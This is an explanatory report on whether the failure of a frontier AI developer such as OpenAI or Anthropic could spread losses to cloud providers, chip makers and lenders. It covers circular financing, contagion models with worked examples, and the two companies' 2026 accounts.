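# Could the collapse of a frontier AI developer spread to cloud providers and investors?

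## How AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and lenders are tied together

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and sell access to them. Few companies own enough computing capacity to train and run such models, so the two developers rent most of theirs from cloud providers. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Smaller providers such as CoreWeave, called specialist AI clouds, rent out almost nothing except AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. Owners of data-centre buildings and chip makers, above all Nvidia, supply the cloud providers, and banks, bondholders and funds lend to all of these companies.

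The AI supply chain is unusual because developers have promised to buy computing for years ahead, in amounts far above their present revenue, while several of their suppliers own shares in them. A deal in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees its own customer is called a circular deal. If the developer in such a deal went bankrupt, the supplier would lose a customer and an investment at once.

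### One dollar through the chain

Suppose, using illustrative figures rather than estimates, that an investor pays OpenAI one dollar for new shares. OpenAI spends 30 cents on salaries and other costs and pays 70 cents to a cloud provider. The provider spends 20 cents on electricity and on rent to the owner of the data centre, spends 40 cents on servers, and keeps 10 cents. The server maker, typically a Taiwanese manufacturer, keeps 5 cents and pays Nvidia 35 cents for the chips. Nvidia pays its own staff and suppliers 15 cents and has 20 cents left. If it spends those 20 cents on new OpenAI shares, a fifth of the original dollar returns to OpenAI.

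In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, Zitron (2026), a critic of the industry, traces the same loop starting from Nvidia and concedes that such a roundabout loop is hard to explain. In a shorter loop, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and rents computing power to it. Amazon and Google each do the same with Anthropic.

The cloud provider has to buy the servers and secure the building before the developer pays any rent, so it spends its own cash or borrows. When it borrows, its lenders come to depend on a developer with which they may have no contract.

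The chips in this loop are real, and somebody uses the computing. But 80 cents of the dollar left the loop in the first round, so the loop cannot continue for long without new money from paying users, investors or lenders. The harder problem is interpreting the sales figures, because when a chip maker's investment helps to pay for its own chips, an outsider cannot easily tell how many chips customers would have bought without it. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI companies' revenue forecasts may reflect such arrangements. In November, the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

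### The four kinds of tie

Losses travel along contracts and ownership, and the kind of tie determines who bears them and how large they can get.

| Tie | What it consists of | Who loses if the developer fails | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute commitment | A developer's contractual promise to buy computing capacity over several years | The cloud provider | The provider stops serving and can rent the capacity to someone else |
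| Shareholding | A supplier or investor owns part of the developer | The shareholder | The value of the stake |
| Guarantee | A stronger firm agrees to pay if a weaker one does not | The guarantor, in place of the lender or landlord | The sum guaranteed |
| Loan or lease | A lender provides money, or an owner provides a building or chips | The lender or owner, and then whoever lent to the owner | The resale or re-letting value of the asset |

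A compute commitment usually includes a minimum commitment, which the developer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Losses can also spread from the cloud provider to the developer. If the provider fails or falls behind on construction, the developer loses capacity it needed to earn revenue.

A shareholder's loss is milder. An investor that bought its stake with its own money loses money but owes nobody anything. The danger arises when the investor has borrowed to buy the shares or pledged them as security for other loans, because a fall in their value can then trigger demands for repayment.

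Guarantees are harder to see, because the guarantor pays nothing until something goes wrong. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the US Federal Reserve's November stability report, chip makers often guarantee the resale value of the chips that secure a loan. If a chip maker guarantees that a batch of chips will still be worth $40 million in three years, and the chips then sell for $15 million, it owes the other $25 million. It would have to pay when used chips were cheap, which is also when it would struggle to sell new ones. The Federal Reserve noted that the same chip makers and large cloud companies often make equity investments alongside this kind of lending, and that they may therefore be far more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

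Loans and leases create the longest chains. A developer may rent from a specialist AI cloud, which leases a building from a data-centre owner. That owner may have borrowed from a private credit fund (which makes loans outside the banks and the public markets), and the fund may have borrowed from a bank. If the developer stops paying, the loss moves along the chain until it reaches a firm that can cover it from its own resources, so a rich firm near the start protects all the firms after it.

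### Contract backlog is neither cash nor a debt already owed

News reports often measure these ties by contract backlog, which is the revenue a supplier expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned. Companies report it in their accounts as "remaining performance obligations". The supplier still has to do the work before the customer owes anything for it.

Suppose a cloud provider signs a five-year contract worth $100 million, at $20 million a year. When it signs, its backlog rises by $100 million but its bank balance does not change. To serve the customer, it buys chips for $40 million, leases a building for five years at $4 million a year, and expects to spend $3 million a year on electricity and staff. Costs total $75 million over the five years, leaving a planned profit of $25 million.

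Now suppose the customer stops paying after one year. This wipes out $80 million of backlog, but the provider's actual loss is smaller. It has collected $20 million and spent $47 million, and it still owes $16 million on the lease. If the chips and the building then go unused, the provider saves the $12 million it would have spent on electricity and staff, and its total loss is $43 million. If it finds another customer at half the old price, the loss shrinks to $15 million. If the first customer had cancelled before the provider bought or leased anything, the provider would have lost only the profit it had hoped for. The provider may also have a legal claim for breach of contract, though a bankrupt customer rarely pays such claims in full.

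So the loss depends on what the provider has already spent or promised to serve the customer, and on how much of that it can recover. Backlog is a poor guide to either, and can understate the loss as well as overstate it. Suppose the lease in the example runs for fifteen years instead of five, because the provider counted on finding new customers later. The provider then owes another $40 million in rent, and if the building stays empty, the loss reaches $83 million, slightly more than the lost backlog. Such long commitments are plausible. According to the Bank of England's July report, the debt behind AI building has tended to run for more than ten years, while frontier data centres can quickly become outdated if they cannot support the latest chips.

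### Credit ratings, default swaps and special-purpose vehicles

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D for default. Ratings of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower ratings are high yield, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold little or no junk debt, so a borrower that drops below investment grade loses a large group of lenders and pays higher interest to the rest.

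A credit default swap is a contract that insures a lender against a borrower's default. At a price of 200 basis points, or two per cent, a lender pays $200,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The price rises when traders think default is more likely, but also when many lenders want protection at the same time.

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company created to own an asset, such as a data centre, and borrow against it. Its lenders rely on the rent and the building for repayment, and cannot claim against the company that set it up unless that company has guaranteed the debt. The debt can therefore stay off that company's balance sheet. The Bank of England warned in July that such structures may put more debt on each asset and make it harder to identify who ultimately bears the risk.

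### How the ties formed

The pattern began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI got both money and computing power from Microsoft, which gained a demanding customer and a share in OpenAI's success. Amazon and Google followed in 2023 with investments in Anthropic, which rents capacity from both. In these years the large technology companies paid for their data centres mainly with cash from their existing businesses, and the failure of a developer would have left them with a bad investment and some spare servers.

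In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing capacity, but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. On the same day OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. That September Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed in turn to install millions of Nvidia chips in new data centres. In October OpenAI agreed to buy chips from AMD, another chip maker, in a deal that could also give it up to a tenth of AMD's shares if it met certain milestones. Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that by then almost every article expressing worry about an AI bust mentioned the circular deals.

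Many of these headline sums were ceilings or plans, not binding debts. Borrowing turned plans into obligations. The Bank of England's December *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. By the Bank's July 2026 report, analysts' estimates of 2028 investment by five of the biggest data-centre builders (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which the Bank calls hyperscalers) had risen from below $600 billion to above $1 trillion.

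Debt issuance for advanced computing then grew to more than $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by 樊. The shift to debt matters as much as the amount. Shareholders can absorb a loss and wait, but a borrower that misses a payment is in default, and its lenders can then seize assets or push it into bankruptcy.

Recorded debt is the smaller part of the big technology companies' obligations. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that seven companies' leases, contracts and guarantees had grown faster than their debt. Those companies' recorded debt was a little over $800 billion in mid-2026, according to *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Bank of England's total for a slightly different group of companies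 was just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The Fed and Bank of England totals therefore overlap, and neither is a forecast of losses. They mainly measure what the large technology companies have promised to landlords, chip makers and lenders, not what OpenAI or Anthropic has promised to those technology companies.

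### Two views of the same web

On one view, the failure of one developer would spread to all the firms tied to it. Many suppliers have borrowed and built in expectation of revenue from the same two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the firms that guarantee the borrowing depend on the same demand. Zitron, who argues this most forcefully, rejects the idea that many other customers are ready to use the capacity. He cites analysts' estimates that the two developers provide more than 70 per cent of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If those estimates are right, demand for AI computing depends heavily on two customers, though AI revenue is only a part of what those three companies earn.

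Central bankers express the worry more cautiously, and are mainly concerned that investors and lenders may not know who is exposed. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and judged that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to another. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). His colleague Michelle Bowman made a similar point about counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract does not pay or deliver, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Lenders who cannot tell which firms are exposed may pull back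 from all of them, including sound ones. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the wider field, but that figure includes loans to the technology giants and to utilities, so it is a poor guide to how much a bank would lose if one developer went bankrupt.

The opposing view is that the largest firms can absorb the losses. Most of the five hyperscalers had low debt and ratings of AA− or above in July 2026, well above junk, and the Federal Reserve cited their strong cash flow as a reason they had needed to borrow less than a boom of this size would otherwise require. A company in that position can write off its shares in a developer, take back the servers and still pay its own landlords and lenders, which would stop the losses from spreading further. The second half of 2026 offers some support for this view, as the Bank of England found that investors' expectations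 for AI earnings had swung repeatedly since July with only limited spillovers between markets. However, this was a fairly mild test because no major developer defaulted during those months. The hyperscalers' capacity to absorb losses is also shrinking. The Bank's July figures show a decline in their free cash flow, the money left after investment, with forecasts of a further fall.

Each view fits some firms better than others. Microsoft could survive a loss that would ruin a specialist AI cloud with borrowed chips and one dominant customer. How far the damage spreads therefore depends heavily on which firms sit between the developer and the lenders, and even more on why the developer failed. In October 2026 customers wanted more AI computing than providers could supply, so a provider that lost one tenant could expect to find another. If a developer failed through mismanagement during that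 shortage, its rivals would probably take over much of the capacity. If it failed because customers no longer wanted to pay for AI, its suppliers would be seeking new tenants when there were too few, and the guarantees on chips and buildings would fall due at the same time.

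## How models of financial contagion work, with a worked example

A contagion model calculates how much each firm in a group loses when one of them runs short of money. The modeller lists what each firm owes the others and what it earns from outside the group, then takes money away from one firm and traces the losses through the rest. Economists built most of these models for banks, which lend heavily to one another. The same arithmetic works for an AI developer, its cloud provider and the provider's lenders, although some of the assumptions fit these firms badly.

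Losses can spread in two ways. In direct contagion, a firm fails to pay what it owes under its contracts, so its creditors lose money. In common exposure, many firms lose money at once because they hold similar assets or depend on the same demand, even if they have no contract with the firm that failed.

### Paying what you owe or what you have

Whether a firm can pay its debts can depend on whether other firms pay theirs. Firm A can pay if B pays it, B can pay if C pays it, and C may be waiting for A. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) solves for all the payments at once, using three rules from bankruptcy law. A firm never pays out more than it has. Its shareholders receive nothing until its creditors have been paid in full. If the money falls short, creditors of equal rank share it in proportion to what the firm owes each of them.

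Each firm's payment then follows from one formula:

pᵢ = min( Dᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here pᵢ is the total that firm i pays, Dᵢ is the total it owes, and eᵢ is the money it has from outside the group. πⱼᵢ is the share of firm j's debts that j owes to i, so the sum is everything the other firms pay to i. Each firm pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has. Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies the formula for every firm at once, and that under mild conditions exactly one does.

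In an invented example, a developer has $100 million and owes a cloud provider $60 million for a year's computing. The provider has $20 million from other customers and owes its lenders $50 million. Then the developer's money falls to $20 million.

| Case | What the provider has | What the lenders receive | What the lenders lose | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has 100 and pays in full | 20 + 60 = 80 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
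| The developer has only 20 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| The developer has only 20, and the provider re-lets the capacity for 10 | 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer has only 20, and the provider has 200 from other customers | 200 + 20 = 220 | 50 | 0 | 170 |

The developer's payment falls 40 short, but the lenders lose only 10 because the provider's own cushion absorbs the first 30. If the provider can rent the idle capacity to someone else for at least 10, the lenders lose nothing. They also lose nothing if the provider receives 200 from other customers, even if the capacity stays unused.

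The developer's loss of 80 is split among three groups. Its shareholders lose the 40 they would have kept, the provider's shareholders lose 30, and the lenders lose 10. The formula distributes the initial loss without adding to it, so it understates the losses in a real bankruptcy, where lawyers' fees, delay and departing customers destroy more value.

The provider's loss also depends on the developer's other debts. If the developer also owed 60 to a chip maker whose claim ranked equally with the provider's, the two creditors would split its 20 evenly. The provider would get 10 instead of 20, and its lenders would lose 20 instead of 10, although nothing in the provider's own accounts had changed.

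To find the payments in a large group, Eisenberg and Noe first assume that everyone pays in full, then check who could not. In the example, only the developer fails this check. They then reduce its payment to 20 and check again, and now the provider fails as well. They repeat this until a round produces no new failures. The round in which a firm fails helps show whose losses caused the failure. The developer fails in the first round because of its own losses, which then cause the provider to fail in the second.

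Circular debts can add up to an alarming total and still leave one firm financially healthy. A 1999 draft of the paper, which Bleicher (2010), in *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*, placed in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's files, works through an example of four firms with 1.00 of outside income between them. Three of them owe money in a circle, and the fourth owes money to one of the three. When all four settle, three default on part of their debts, and the only solvent firm ends up with the whole 1.00. The draft also describes Kuwait's Al-Manakh stock market, where traders had written each other about 29,000 post-dated cheques. When the market collapsed in 1982, they owed each other more than four times Kuwait's GDP. A trader who owed 100 and expected 95 from others would be 5 short if they paid and 100 short if they did not. The total headline value of circular AI deals likewise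 does not show which of those two positions each firm is in.

### Losses before anyone defaults

Under the clearing formula, a creditor loses nothing as long as its debtor can pay in full. If the developer's assets fall from 100 to 88, it still pays the full 60 it owes. But a buyer of the provider's claim would probably offer less for it, because the developer has less left to absorb further losses.

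DebtRank, a method that Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, counts losses at this earlier stage. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, derived a linear version of it from ordinary balance sheets. It works with equity, which is what a firm owns minus what it owes. When a borrower's equity falls by some percentage, every claim on that borrower loses the same percentage of its value. The effect on a lender depends on how large the claim is compared with the lender's own equity:

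fall in lender's equity = (claim on borrower ÷ lender's equity) × fall in borrower's equity

In the example, the developer's equity is 100 − 60 = 40, and the provider's is 20 + 60 − 50 = 30. If the developer's equity falls by 30 per cent, from 40 to 28, the provider loses 60/30 × 0.3, or 60 per cent, of its equity. A diversified provider with 200 from other customers has equity of 200 + 60 − 50 = 210, so it loses 60/210 × 0.3, or about 9 per cent. Both providers hold the same contract with the developer, so the percentages differ only because the diversified provider has more equity.

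For a whole network, Bardoscia and colleagues repeat this step round after round:

hᵢ(t+1) = min{ 1 , hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ [ hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1) ] }

The term hᵢ(t) is the share of its original equity that firm i has lost by round t, and it cannot exceed 1. The term Λᵢⱼ is i's claim on j divided by i's original equity. This ratio is 2 for the first provider in the example. Each round passes on only the new losses from the round before. Once a firm has lost all its equity, the model treats it as bankrupt and its creditors recover nothing.

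These rules can turn a small real loss into a larger paper loss. In the example, the developer lost 12, but the provider writes down its claim by 18, which is 30 per cent of 60. The provider's lenders then write down their loans by 60 per cent, or 30. Under the clearing formula, the developer had to lose 80 before the lenders lost 10. Cloud providers also do not revalue a service contract every time a customer's share price moves. Linear DebtRank is therefore better at ranking firms by how exposed they are than at predicting how much money their creditors will lose.

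*Distress propagation in complex networks* (2015) later softened the rule by adding a parameter, α, that sets how weak a borrower must be before its troubles affect its lenders much. At α = 0 the model is linear DebtRank. As α grows, borrowers pass on less of their small losses, until only an outright default matters. The results for European banks depended strongly on α, and nobody knows the right value for a cloud contract, so applying the method to AI companies requires caution.

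When firms have claims on each other in a loop, a shock can return to the firm where it started. Suppose the provider's claim on the developer is twice the provider's equity, and the developer's claim on the provider, perhaps an investment the provider has promised but not yet paid, is a quarter of the developer's equity. Each trip round the loop multiplies a shock by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the shock fades. If the developer's claim were three quarters of its equity, each trip would multiply the shock by 1.5, and the shock would grow until one of the firms went bankrupt. Bardoscia and colleagues proved the general version. A shock dies out if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Λ, a number that measures the combined strength of all the loops, is below 1. If the eigenvalue is above 1, at least one firm defaults, however small the original shock. The 2012 version of DebtRank let each bank pass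 on distress only once, so it tended to underestimate losses in networks with loops.

Bardoscia and colleagues tested their version on 183 listed European banks, using balance sheets from 2008 to 2013. In their model, a fall of half a per cent in the value of every bank's outside assets led to total losses about three times as large as the direct ones in normal years, and about six times as large during the financial crisis. The banks that could do the most damage to others were also the most vulnerable. But the balance sheets gave only each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, so the researchers generated 100 plausible networks that matched those totals and averaged across them. Nobody observed losses on that scale spreading between those banks.

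### Why the same network can absorb a small shock and spread a large one

A firm with more partners loses less from any one of them, but losses can reach it by more routes. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that whether a firm is safer with many partners or few depends on the size of the shock.

In their model, n banks have borrowed from one another and invested in projects. Each project normally returns a. Each bank must pay v to senior creditors, such as depositors, employees and the tax authorities, before repaying other banks. The spare money in the system is therefore n(a − v). A shock then cuts the return on one bank's project.

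Suppose ten banks owe each other large debts, and each can absorb a loss of 3, for a total of 30. If every bank has borrowed equally from all the others, a shock of 20 to one bank ruins only that bank, because the other nine share the loss and can absorb it. If the banks form a ring, in which each owes money to just one neighbour, the failed bank's neighbour takes the whole loss and may fail too. For small shocks, then, the densely connected network is the safest arrangement and the ring is the most fragile.

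A shock of 40 exceeds the 30 that the system has to spare, so every bank in the densely connected network now defaults. Fewer banks default in a network split into weakly connected groups, because banks outside the group hit by the shock have few claims on it. More of the loss falls instead on the failed bank's senior creditors.

Several shocks at once have the same effect as one big one. With p simultaneous shocks, the system can absorb up to n(a − v)/p from each. The ten banks could survive a single shock of 20, but two shocks of 20 would exceed the limit, which falls to 15 per shock. If disappointing demand for AI weakened OpenAI and Anthropic together, suppliers that could have coped with either failure alone might not cope with both.

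Acemoglu and colleagues also propose a measure called harmonic distance, which describes how close one bank is to another's failure. A bank's distance from a failing bank is 1 plus the average distance of the banks it has lent to, weighted by how much it has lent to each. The failing bank's own distance is zero. A bank with claims only on the failing bank is at distance 1, and a second bank with claims only on the first is at distance 2. If the second bank instead splits its claims equally between the failing bank and the first bank, its distance is 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. When a shock is large enough for the failing bank to default even on its senior creditors, every bank within some critical distance also defaults. Counting links can therefore mislead, because a bank several steps away may still be close if nearly all its money leads back to one borrower.

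The model's main weakness when applied to AI is that it assumes all banks have equal claims and debts. One extension lets banks differ in size, but it scales each bank's whole balance sheet by the same factor, so a big bank has the same proportions as a small one. Companies in the AI supply chain differ most in those proportions. The result of the worked example depended on this difference, because the two providers had identical contracts but very different cushions.

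### Fire sales

A fire sale is a forced sale at a low price. It spreads losses through common exposure, because the low price also reduces the value of similar assets that other firms hold.

Suppose that two specialist AI cloud providers each own chips worth 100 and have borrowed 80, and that their loan agreements cap the debt at 80 per cent of the chips' value. One of them loses its main tenant and sells its chips, which pushes the market price down by 10 per cent. The other still has all its customers, but its chips are now worth 90, and its debt of 80 is about 89 per cent of that. If it has no spare cash, it must sell chips worth 40 and repay 40 to get back to the cap, which leaves debt of 40 against chips worth 50. A loss of 10 has forced a sale of 40, which pushes the price down again. With 8 in spare cash, it could have repaid enough of the loan to keep all its chips.

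*Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* applied this kind of reasoning to the largest institutional holders of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt during the crisis of 2010–2012. In the simulations, the system had a stable state, in which shocks caused no major losses, and an unstable one, in which the damage was devastating. The biggest holders usually mattered most, but in the unstable state some smaller ones did too. The simulated sequence of events closely matched the real one, but the researchers had set the model's parameters using data from the same crisis, so the match is weak evidence that the model could predict another crisis.

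Acemoglu and colleagues include a related effect in their network model. A bank that is short of money can abandon its project early, but recovers only a fraction of what the project would have been worth. The higher that fraction, the larger the shock the system can absorb. They note that the fraction may be low in a fire sale, or when a bankruptcy freezes payments.

For a cloud provider, re-letting capacity is the equivalent of selling an asset. The provider in the worked example needed to recover a quarter of its lost revenue to protect its lenders. That would be much harder if other providers were looking for tenants at the same time.

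### What happened to suppliers when their customers went bankrupt

*Credit Contagion from Counterparty Risk* (Jorion and Zhang, 2009) was the first paper to directly measure how much a company's bankruptcy costs the firms it owes money to. US court filings list a bankrupt company's largest unsecured creditors, which have no claim on any particular asset. The working-paper version (Jorion and Zhang, 2008) used these lists to match 251 bankruptcies between 1999 and 2005 with 570 publicly traded creditors.

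Over the eleven days around the filing, the creditors' shares fell on average 1.9 per cent more than market and industry movements would explain. Industrial creditors, mostly suppliers with unpaid bills, lost 2.3 per cent. Banks and other financial creditors lost 0.3 per cent, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. In a smaller sample covering 128 bankruptcies, the price of insuring creditors' debt with credit default swaps rose by about 5 basis points, roughly the gap between an A and an A− rating.

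These averages are small because the debts were small, at about 0.3 per cent of the creditor's market value. In six cases the bankrupt company was a major customer, accounting for more than a tenth of the supplier's sales, and the debt averaged 11 per cent of the supplier's market value. Those suppliers' shares fell by 23 per cent over eleven days and by 53 per cent over seventy days. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a cloud provider with one dominant tenant resembles these suppliers much more than it resembles the typical creditor in the sample.

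Jorion and Zhang divide the supplier's loss into two parts, each measured as a share of its market value:

loss = unpaid debt × (1 − recovery rate) + value of lost future business

The recovery rate is the share of the debt that the creditor gets back. The case of the music distributor Handleman shows why the lost business matters. When Kmart, its second-largest customer, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing it $64 million, Handleman's market value fell by close to $100 million within about a month, which was more than the entire debt. Across the wider sample, creditors' market value fell by about one dollar on average for each dollar they could expect to lose on the debt, and by about $2.26 when the customer was closing down instead of reorganising.

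Creditors also had more trouble later. Within a year, agencies had downgraded 24 per cent of the industrial creditors with credit ratings, compared with 8 per cent of similar firms. About 2 per cent had left the stock exchange in distress, compared with 0.3 per cent of similar firms. It is less clear how much of this the bankruptcies caused. Jorion and Zhang searched for news about all 169 downgrades, including those of financial creditors, and found only eight with reports that the earlier bankruptcy had severely affected the creditor.

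Share prices often fall long before a company files for bankruptcy, so a measurement that starts at the filing can miss much of the damage. *Inter-firm linkages and the wealth effects of financial distress* (Hertzel, Li and colleagues, 2008) found important losses both before and at the filing, which reached beyond the bankrupt firm's competitors to companies along its supply chain. *Spreading the Misery* (Kolay, Lemmon and Tashjian, 2016) looked for the first public news of trouble in the year before the filing. Over the five days around that news, major suppliers' shares fell by an average of 7.3 per cent, and those of the troubled firm's customers fell by 1.4 per cent.

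The average of 7.3 per cent combines two very different results. Suppliers lost little or nothing when the bankrupt customer had a sound business but too much debt, and was likely to come through Chapter 11, the US procedure in which a company keeps operating while it restructures its debts or sells its business. Suppliers' shares fell by 19 per cent when the customer's business itself was failing and the firm was unlikely to survive. Kolay and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the cost of replacing the customer. Losses were larger for suppliers that relied more on that customer, spent more on research and development, or belonged to a more concentrated industry, while the likely loss on unpaid bills explained little. In the year after the bankruptcy, suppliers' profit margins fell and their overheads rose, but both effects seemed temporary.

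This is further evidence that the damage from an AI developer's failure would depend heavily on why it failed. A developer with plenty of paying users but contracts it couldn't afford could drop some of those contracts and keep buying computing, which it couldn't do if its users had left.

Lenders react as well. *The Financial Implications of Supply Chain Changes* found that after a customer announced its bankruptcy, the interest margin on suppliers' loans rose by roughly 20 per cent, for example from 2 percentage points to about 2.4. Lenders also attached more conditions. Ağca, Babich, Birge and Wu studied credit default swaps from 2003 to 2014 and concluded that credit shocks follow the supply chains of distressed companies, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Financial Contagion Spreads through Supply Chains* (2018). A supplier that rarely borrows can ignore a higher margin for a while,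 but a specialist AI cloud that is still buying chips on credit would pay more on its next loan.

Direct contagion and common exposure can also reinforce each other. Jorion and Zhang simulated 100 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of defaulting in a year, whose fortunes partly rose and fell together. In the worst one in 10,000 simulated years, 23 companies defaulted. That figure rose to 29 when they assumed that each default would raise the chance of default for three other companies from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and to 65 when each default affected ten others. With three affected companies, the average number of defaults per year barely changed, so an observer would learn little about the danger from a long run of ordinary years.

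### How a cloud contract differs from a bank loan

A borrower owes the full amount of a bank loan from the day the bank pays it out, but a compute commitment becomes payable gradually, as the provider supplies the capacity. The clearing formula cannot represent this because it settles every debt on a single date. Suppose the developer in the example has signed up for five years at 60 a year. If the modeller enters the full 300 as a debt, the developer, with its 100, looks insolvent even in a year when it can comfortably pay its bill. Entering only this year's 60 leaves out the next four years of revenue, which the provider may have counted on to repay its own loans.

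A provider also gets its capacity back when a customer stops paying, while a bank cannot take back money that the borrower has spent. Linear DebtRank leaves this out because it assumes that creditors of a bankrupt firm recover nothing. The clearing formula can include re-letting the capacity, as the worked example did, but only if the modeller supplies the price. That price depends on what has happened to the rest of the market, which a contagion model is supposed to work out.

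Renegotiation can turn the lenders' loss into a delay. The developer, which owes the provider 60 but has only 20, might offer that 20 now and another 15 next year. The provider could then pay its lenders 40 now and ask them to wait a year for the remaining 10, which it would pay out of the 15. If everyone agrees and the developer survives, the lenders eventually get all their money. The provider has a motive to agree, because if it cut off the developer's computing, the developer would lose the revenue it needs to repay the debt. Suppliers often extend extra credit to troubled customers in practice. Kolay and colleagues found that they were more likely to do so if the customer would probably survive and would be costly to replace.

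The contract terms that decide these outcomes are often secret. Suppose the developer's minimum commitment is 30 instead of 60. If it stops using the servers and pays only 20, the provider can claim 10 from it instead of 40. The provider's revenue and the immediate loss to its lenders are the same in both cases, but with the smaller commitment the lenders might recover much less later in court. Rights to cancel, delay or hand capacity to another tenant matter in the same way. Researchers who lack the details of bank lending can generate many plausible networks and average over them. This works less well when a few very large contracts make up most of the network, because a wrong guess about one of them can change the result.

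These gaps may help to explain why models of this kind have made little progress with AI companies. The closest attempt from 2025 or 2026 appears to be *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026), which models a security breach at an AI vendor spreading to the banks that use its software. It combines an epidemic model, in which the breach spreads between vendors that serve the same bank, with a model of losses passing from bank to bank. In a synthetic system of 60 vendors and 220 banks, breaches that began at the most critical vendors caused average losses about eight times as large as those that began at mid-ranking ones, although the top vendors scored only about three times as high for criticality. Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast for a real institution. The model also doesn't cover vendors running out of money or leaving a cloud provider with an unpaid bill.

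## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay, and what happens if one cannot

Neither developer was about to miss a payment in early December 2026. Anthropic was close to breaking even on its operations and had just raised about $105 billion by listing its shares, while OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue and had not managed to close a $20 billion funding round.

### The accounts side by side

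Anthropic's figures come from its S-1, the prospectus a company files with US regulators before listing, and from the amendments it filed in November. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from investor documents and people who spoke to reporters.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss in that quarter, including stock-based pay | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
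| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | More than $100 billion (weak source) | $131.9 billion |
| New money since then | Seeking $20 billion | About $105 billion |
| Cash flow | $45 billion outflow expected for 2026 | $3.9 billion inflow in the first half of 2026 |
| Total for computing | $856 billion, planned for 2026–2030 | $900.9 billion, signed, running to 2045 |
| Due within 12 months of 30 September | Not published | $70.7 billion |
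| How long the cash would last with no revenue at all | About 14 months | About 40 months |

OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That figure leaves out pay in the form of shares, which *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) puts at $2.6 billion. Adding it gives the $13.5 billion loss reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted loss is the better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its bills, because paying staff in shares uses no cash, but the $13.5 billion figure is the fairer comparison with Anthropic. OpenAI's adjusted loss is shrinking relative to revenue, from 150 per cent in the second quarter to 109 per cent in the third.

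Reported revenues overstate the gap between the two companies, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This choice can change reported revenue substantially. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The earlier figure had apparently counted partner sales in full.

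Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributed the change mainly to two items. One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The other was $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at a much higher price than Anthropic pays under its long contracts. Anthropic therefore lost money that quarter partly because it had signed up for too little computing in advance.

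Anthropic's net losses of $66.3 billion in the second quarter and $23.3 billion in the third are mostly an accounting effect. Investors had lent it money through notes that convert into shares. When the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to book the increase as a loss, although it involved no cash payment. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a similar gap between its operating loss of $20.9 billion and its net loss of $60.4 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

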